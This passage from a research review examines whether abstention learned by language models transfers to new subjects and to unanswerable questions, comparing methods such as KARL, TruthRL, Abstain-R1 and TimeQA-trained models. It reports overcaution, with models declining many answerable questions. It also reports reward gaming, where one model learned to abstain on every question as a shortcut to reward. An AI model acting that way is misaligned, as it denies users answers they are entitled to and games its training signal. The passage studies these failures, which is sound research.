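A user who can easily check the answers would prefer Astra, while one for whom errors have serious consequences would clearly prefer Argon. Both are finished products, so we can't tell from the figures which part of their training made Argon more cautious than Astra.

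Scores have risen sharply in a year. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in the test's early days that only four of 40 models scored above zero, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 13. Fable 5.2 has since scored 67 on a version where most models score lower than on the original. But it gave about 12 wrong answers for every 79 correct ones, so it would score worse than a model that always abstains if the penalty for an error were more than about six and a half times the reward for a correct answer. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.9, it would score about −29.

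## Whether learned abstention carries over to new subjects and new kinds of question

Developers cannot train a model on every kind of question that users will ask, so it matters how far learned abstention carries over to new ones. Terven and colleagues' selector had positive utility on TriviaQA, where they calibrated it, but negative utility on NQ-Open, even though both datasets consist of short factual questions.

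Researchers have used two kinds of test to see whether learned abstention carries over, one much harder than the other. The easier kind changes the subject but keeps the same reason for abstaining. For example, a model that has learned to decline general-knowledge questions it can't answer might be tested on medical questions it can't answer. The harder kind introduces a new reason for abstaining, such as a false premise in the question.

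Transfer has to show up as more accurate answers to the questions the model still attempts, or as a wider gap between how often it declines unanswerable and answerable questions. A higher abstention rate alone is not enough to pass either test, because training may only have made the model more likely to say "I don't know" to any question. If it abstained at random, the accuracy of its remaining answers would not change, and it would decline answerable and unanswerable questions equally often.

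### New subjects, same reason to abstain

Gao and colleagues trained their KARL models only on Natural Questions, then tested them on general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). On BioASQ, the Llama model's wrong answers fell from 43.9% before training to 9.5% after, while its correct answers rose from 55.8% to 57.7%.

Some of that improvement does not come from abstention. Training with a binary reward on the same questions raised the share of correct answers on BioASQ to 66.0%, so abstaining lowered KARL's accuracy by about eight points. The binary-reward model always answers, so it is a better baseline than the untrained model for judging whether KARL declined the right questions. In the table, arrows point from the binary-reward model's results to KARL's. The last two rows are the reasoning tasks BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed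 set of difficult problems) and GSM8K.

| Question set | Llama: abstained (%) | Llama: accuracy of answers given (%) | Qwen: abstained (%) | Qwen: accuracy of answers given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (as in training) | 40.6 | 56.3 → 71.9 | 49.5 | 37.0 → 52.1 |
| BioASQ | 32.8 | 66.0 → 85.9 | 35.2 | 60.7 → 66.4 |
| TriviaQA | 23.5 | 76.8 → 88.8 | 30.9 | 64.2 → 74.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.1 | 82.4 → 88.0 | 2.3 | 87.6 → 89.3 |
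| BIG-Bench Hard | 11.3 | 63.2 → 70.5 | 7.4 | 71.6 → 73.2 |
| GSM8K | 1.3 | 85.2 → 87.2 | 0.4 | 91.4 → 90.8 |

Both models' answers became more accurate on all three unfamiliar sets of factual questions, so the abstentions were not random. The models also had not learned to abstain at a fixed rate, since across the first four rows they abstained less on the sets where the binary-reward model was more accurate.

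The pattern does not hold for reasoning questions. The Llama model trained with a binary reward got 37% of BIG-Bench Hard and 34% of BioASQ wrong, but the KARL model abstained about a third as often on BIG-Bench Hard as on BioASQ. It seems to abstain more readily when it lacks a fact than when it has reasoned badly.

Supervised methods carried over worse in the same experiment. R-Tuning made the Llama model abstain on 87.8% of ARC-Challenge questions, even though the model had answered 81.7% of those questions correctly before training. RLKF, which trains on ranked pairs of responses, raised the share of wrong answers on ARC-Challenge from 18.0% to 39.9%.

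TruthRL's results support the same conclusion. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG and also tested on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Without retrieved documents, the accuracy of the Llama model's answers was 28 points higher with the ternary reward than with the binary one on CRAG, and 11 to 24 points higher on the other three sets. For Qwen, the gain was 39 points on CRAG and 16 to 30 on the others. In most cases, the gain on the other sets was therefore about half the CRAG gain or more, but it was smaller than that on Natural Questions for both models.

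With retrieved documents, training on CRAG with R-Tuning lowered the Llama model's share of wrong answers by 10 points on CRAG but by only 3 to 5 points on the other sets. TruthRL lowered it by 24 points on CRAG and by 26 to 57 points on the others. In the tests without documents, the caution learned through supervised training did carry over, but it also reduced correct answers. On Natural Questions, for example, R-Tuning cut Qwen's wrong answers from 60.1% to 12.6% and its correct ones from 27.7% to 11.7%.

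All these models were trained on one set of factual questions and tested on another. The evidence that abstention carries over is weaker when training uses mathematics or supplied documents and the test requires recalling facts from memory. The 4B model from He et al., trained on mathematics and on HotpotQA with its paragraphs supplied, kept answering short factual questions even though only about 8% of its answers were right.

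Wu and colleagues report a more encouraging result for confidence scores. On SimpleQA, their mathematics-trained model had a calibration error comparable to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. But a model that is nearly always wrong can be well calibrated by giving every answer a confidence close to zero, which would not help a developer find the few that are right. The result also doesn't show that the model would abstain on its own.

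### From missing knowledge to questions with no answer

GracefulRL provides a stronger test because both the subject and the reason for abstaining changed between training and evaluation. The model trained on mathematics problems that all had answers, so it learned to say "I don't know" only when it was unlikely to solve a problem. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* reports the model's performance on AbstentionBench, where questions in history, medicine, ethics and other subjects have no answer as posed.

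The test used 8,220 questions from 20 datasets, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. The trained model's average abstention F1 was 0.472 under the instruction for c = 0.2 and 0.677 under the most cautious instruction, c = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size, scored 0.590. The paper calls these results a hint of generalization.

The sentences about caution clearly still affected the model outside mathematics. It is much less clear that the model recognised which questions had no answer, because very different kinds of behaviour could produce these F1 scores. If the share of unanswerable questions in each dataset matched the overall share, these policies would score as follows.

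| Abstains on unanswerable questions (%) | Abstains on answerable questions (%) | Abstention F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 77 | 0.68 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.68 |

The score at c = 0.2 is what a model would get by declining half of the questions at random. The score at c = 0.8 is higher than it would get by declining every question, so the model must have distinguished the two kinds of question to some extent. It could have done so fairly well or hardly at all, and the paper doesn't report the precision and recall that would show which.

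The comparison with the instruction-tuned model has its own problems. A program detected GracefulRL's abstentions by searching for the exact phrase "I don't know", whereas a language model judged the other model's responses. AbstentionBench also penalizes a model for declining an answerable question that is too hard for it, which probably lowers GracefulRL's score because it was trained to decline such questions. A more informative control would give the five sentences about caution to a model that hadn't trained on them, since an instruction can change how often a model abstains without any training.

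*TIAR* does report precision and recall. Its 656 training questions all had reference answers, so most of AbstentionBench again tests new reasons for abstaining. The table shows results for one dataset from each of the benchmark's six scenarios.

| Scenario | Llama-3.1-8B: recall (%) | Precision (%) | Qwen3-8B: recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 100.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 65.7 |
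| Underspecified intent | 92.4 | 77.9 | 85.3 | 98.1 |
| Stale information | 75.1 | 73.9 | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| Subjective | 69.7 | 83.9 | 90.8 | 83.8 |
| Underspecified context | 63.8 | 99.1 | 97.6 | 90.7 |
| False premise | 46.7 | 77.3 | 89.5 | 71.8 |

These figures show how the models fail, which F1 does not. On the underspecified-context set, the Llama model almost never declines a solvable mathematics problem, but it fails to decline more than a third of those that lack a condition. It also accepts over half of the false premises. Qwen catches most of the missing conditions and false premises, but when it declines a problem on those two sets, it is wrong more often than Llama.

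It is doubtful that the training produced these abilities. The paper gives no results for the untrained models, but it compares five training methods. On false premises, the Llama model's recall was between 45.6% and 47.0% after all five, although they ranged from supervised imitation to TIAR's adjusted advantages. Qwen's recall was between 87.7% and 90.2% after four of the five. This similarity suggests that recall in this scenario depends mainly on the starting model. The reinforcement runs also lasted only 20 updates.

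Much larger models also miss many false premises. In a separate comparison in the same paper, three leading models of late 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3) detected between 56% and 67% of them.

### From flawed mathematics problems to other flawed questions

Abstain-R1's reinforcement stage instead used SUM, the set of mathematics problems that o3-mini had made unanswerable. Liang and colleagues tested the model in eight subjects. The table gives its abstention rates before and after all training stages.

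| Subject | Abstained on unanswerable (%) | Abstained on answerable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 10 → 98 | 34 → 21 |
| Biology | 20 → 82 | 34 → 25 |
| Reading comprehension | 2.5 → 76 | 23.5 → 29 |
| Fact-checking | 12 → 73 | 47 → 50 |
| Mathematics | 6.4 → 68.6 | 4.5 → 0.4 |
| World knowledge | 20.5 → 58.5 | 21.5 → 39 |
| Medicine | 0 → 53 | 5 → 11 |
| Ethics | 8 → 31 | 0 → 8 |

Training widened the gap between how often the model declined unanswerable questions and how often it declined answerable ones in every subject. In fact-checking, the untrained model had declined answerable questions about four times as often as unanswerable ones, but after training it declined unanswerable ones more often. The improvement was most mixed in world knowledge, because the model also began to decline many more answerable questions.

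These figures can't establish transfer because, apart from the SUM problems, the supervised examples in the first training stage came from the same source datasets as the test. The model had already seen what a question with a missing fact looks like in each subject.

The ablation without the supervised start avoids this problem because its model trained only on mathematics. The model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions still rose from 9.4% to 65.1% across the whole test, while its rate on answerable ones fell from 18.8% to 12.5%.

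Liang and colleagues don't break this result down by subject, but a lower limit can be calculated. The figures by subject imply that about a third of the unanswerable test questions were mathematical. Even if the model declined all of these, it must have declined at least 48% of the rest to reach 65.1% overall. The untrained model declined 11% of them.

This result is the best evidence here that abstention can carry over to new kinds of question. Neither shared data nor a general rise in abstaining can explain it. The model can't have relied on o3-mini's writing style, because much of the test comes from existing datasets that o3-mini did not edit. Some of the reasons for abstaining were also new, since the test includes moral dilemmas and questions about things nobody knows.

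A prompt with a single unanswerable example had raised the untrained model's abstention on these questions almost as much as training did. The model could evidently recognise many of them already, so training may have brought out this ability more than it created it.

#### SelfAware and Abstain-QA

Liang and colleagues also used two benchmarks whose sources did not appear among the supervised examples. SelfAware contains 1,032 questions that three annotators agreed were unanswerable, such as philosophical questions and questions about the future. Abstain-R1 declined 91.4% of them, compared with 82.3% for the untrained model and 63.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

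This result is little evidence of transfer. The untrained model already scored close to the maximum, and the supervised examples included unknowable and moral questions from other datasets, so the model had already been trained on these reasons for abstaining. Liang and colleagues also left out SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions, so a model that always abstained would score 100%.

Shi and colleagues used SelfAware to test whether their models' training carried over to factual questions. The approximate averages they report imply that Qwen2.5-7B, after training with the 10% mixture, declined about 85% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions. By the same calculation, their 1.5-billion-parameter model declined roughly 40%, even though it had barely learned to decline flawed mathematics problems. Its abstentions on SelfAware therefore can't have come from that skill, and at least some of the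 larger model's may not have either.

Abstain-QA is more informative because it includes answerable questions. It combines questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition, with exam questions from MMLU and questions from PopQA about well-known and obscure people and things.

| Part | Abstained on unanswerable (%) | Abstained on answerable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Carnatic music | 39.7 → 45.5 | 35.4 → 38.9 |
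| MMLU | 15.0 → 14.6 | 4.6 → 2.6 |
| PopQA | 35.8 → 60.6 | 8.6 → 12.0 |

The transfer was uneven, which the overall rise from 30.0% to 40.1% on unanswerable questions does not show. Nearly all of the improvement comes from PopQA. On Carnatic music, both rates rose by similar amounts, which is close to a general rise in caution. On MMLU, almost nothing changed, although Liang and colleagues' text describes an increase.

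### TimeQA: a model that stopped abstaining elsewhere

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, concluded the opposite, that abstention is difficult to carry over to other domains. They used TimeQA, which pairs questions about facts that change over time with long documents to consult. Its easier half names explicit dates, and its harder half uses vaguer expressions such as "early 1980s". Some questions have no answer for the period they ask about. For example, when asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina in 1966–67, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but the dataset lists him as her husband from 1968 to 1974.

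Zhou and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to imitate step-by-step reasoning by OpenAI's o1, using only examples that reached the right answer (2,119 for the easier half and 1,045 for the harder half). They then used GRPO with groups of four responses. Reinforcement learning failed without the imitation stage.

The reward gave 1 point for answering "No Answer" to an unanswerable question. On an answerable question, the model earned up to 1 point for overlapping with the reference answer's wording and another point for matching it exactly, so a perfect answer was worth twice as much as a correct abstention. Using the required format earned half a point, and nothing else was rewarded.

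This improved the model's answers. Counting correct abstentions, the small model gave an exactly correct response to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, 3.5 and 5.8 points ahead of GPT-4o. Other combinations of rewards raised the score on one half of the dataset and lowered it on the other. For example, adding a reward for similarity in meaning to the two existing rewards raised the score on the harder half to 37.6% but lowered it on the easier half to 33.7%.

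#### Too few unanswerable questions, then too many

Abstention was much harder to get right. In the original training data for the easier half, 12.4% of the questions were unanswerable. Zhou and colleagues also trained on a balanced subset in which 50% were unanswerable. The table shows the results on the 2,866 test questions, of which 322 were unanswerable.

| Unanswerable share in training | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Abstained on answerable (%) | Exactly correct (%) |
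|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 38 | 35 | 9 | 43.4 |
| 50% | 100 | 11 | 100 | 11.2 |

The first model abstained on about 12% of the test questions, close to the share that were unanswerable, so their description of it as largely ignoring abstention is a little harsh. But two-thirds of its abstentions were on questions that had answers. On the harder half of TimeQA, reinforcement learning made the model avoid abstaining and miss many more unanswerable questions.

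The second model abstained on everything. Zhou and colleagues explain that abstaining had become a shortcut that the model could learn faster than answering. The size of the rewards supports this. With half of the questions unanswerable, always abstaining earns 0.5 points per question, and always answering earns as much only if attempts at answerable questions average at least 1 of the 2 available points. By the end of its original run, the trained model averaged only about 1 point on the easier questions, so it probably averaged less at the start.

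#### The results on SQuAD, HellaSwag and MMLU

Zhou and colleagues tested the models on 3,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, of which 1,531 have no answer in the accompanying passage. They also adapted MMLU and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, by removing the correct option from 12% of the questions, which creates a new reason to abstain. SQuAD 2.0 is mostly the weaker test of transfer, because in TimeQA too the answer is missing from the document.

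The reinforcement-trained model correctly abstained on 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable SQuAD questions, compared with 1,266 for the untrained model. The abstention rates on answerable questions suggest that training did not destroy a skill, despite this drop. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of unanswerable questions declined, followed by the percentage of answerable ones. All the reported training was done on the easier half of TimeQA.

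| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 82.7 / 71.3 | 15.0 / 15.2 | 7.5 / 5.9 |
| 1.5B, supervised | 68.7 / 45.3 | 17.9 / 9.1 | 11.7 / 7.6 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 0.7 / 0.3 | 2.1 / 0.1 | 3.3 / 0.1 |
| 7B, untrained | 12.6 / 1.3 | 2.9 / 2.5 | 7.1 / 3.4 |
| 7B, supervised | 69.4 / 22.5 | 13.8 / 7.6 | 17.4 / 5.2 |

The untrained 1.5B model said "No Answer" to most SQuAD questions, whether or not they had answers, and declined 1,047 of the 1,469 that did. It could barely tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones on SQuAD, and could not tell them apart at all on HellaSwag. Reinforcement learning mostly removed this habit of declining indiscriminately.

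The few abstentions that remained were well chosen. On HellaSwag and MMLU together, 13 of the trained model's 15 abstentions were right, whereas about two would have been right if it had abstained at random. The model may therefore still recognise some unanswerable questions, and its main failure may be that its threshold for abstaining is far too high.

Supervised training did carry over. In the 7B model, it raised abstention on unanswerable SQuAD questions from 12.6% to 69.4%, but it also raised abstention on answerable ones from 1.3% to 22.5%. The gap between the two rates grew from 11 to 47 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues say the model partly acquired the ability to abstain. However, the supervised models rarely matched the reference answers exactly on TimeQA, so they were not good systems overall.

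#### Why the outcome differs from Abstain-R1

Zhou and colleagues' reinforcement experiment is a weak test of transfer because the model had barely learned to abstain on TimeQA itself, where its recall was 38% and its precision 35%. By contrast, Abstain-R1 and the larger models trained on SUM abstained on most of the unanswerable questions in the subject they were trained on.

Several features of the training could explain the poor start. The model was small, and in Shi and colleagues' experiments a model of the same size also learned almost nothing from data in which 10% of the questions were unanswerable. A correct abstention received half the reward of a perfect answer. Each group had only four responses, so a model that seldom abstains will often produce no abstention to reinforce. Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so we can't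 tell from their results which of these features mattered.

The model's learned abstention may have been too specific to TimeQA. It still abstained on about one in eight TimeQA questions but on only one in 200 SQuAD questions, although about half of the SQuAD questions warranted abstention. On TimeQA, the model can often find a reason to abstain by comparing the dates in the question with those in the document. Most SQuAD questions lack such a cue. In one failure that Zhou and colleagues describe, the question asks which country no longer uses a certain symbol of pharmacy, and the passage says that the Netherlands often uses it. The model answered "Netherlands" because it found the country associated with the symbol and ignored the words "no longer".

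Spoiled mathematics problems give more varied training, since o3-mini could make five kinds of edit. A model trained on all five can't rely on one kind of check, so variety might matter more for transfer than the subject of the training questions. No experiment has tested this directly, for example by training one model on a single kind of edit and another on all five.

### Willingness to abstain and the ability to see why

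Many of these results make sense if training separately changes how willing a model is to abstain and how well it detects reasons for abstaining. Changes in willingness seem to carry over easily. Reinforcement learning on TimeQA almost eliminated abstention on three unrelated question sets, and GracefulRL's sentences about caution still changed the model's behaviour in history and medicine.

In Kumaran and colleagues' steering experiment, altering Gemma's internal confidence pattern changed how often it abstained. This gives some support to the idea that an internal signal affects a model's willingness to abstain. If training changes how a model responds to such a signal, the effect could easily extend to subjects that the training never covered. But the experiment used only short factual questions that had answers, so it does not establish that the same signal governs abstention on questions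 with a false premise.

Detection is the harder part to transfer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found that a model's confidence tracks whether its answer is correct, but not whether the question is answerable. A model trained to abstain when its confidence is low should therefore do better on unfamiliar subjects, as with KARL and TruthRL, but overlook many false premises and missing conditions. Training on unanswerable questions can also teach a model to use signs that a question can't be answered, which may be why mathematics training without supervised examples carried over so well in Liang and colleagues' ablation.

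This account is an interpretation of separate experiments on models of at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the results come from one training run each. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on questions beyond its knowledge and the other on unanswerable questions, then measure how often each copy abstains in each of AbstentionBench's six scenarios, with the original model as a baseline.
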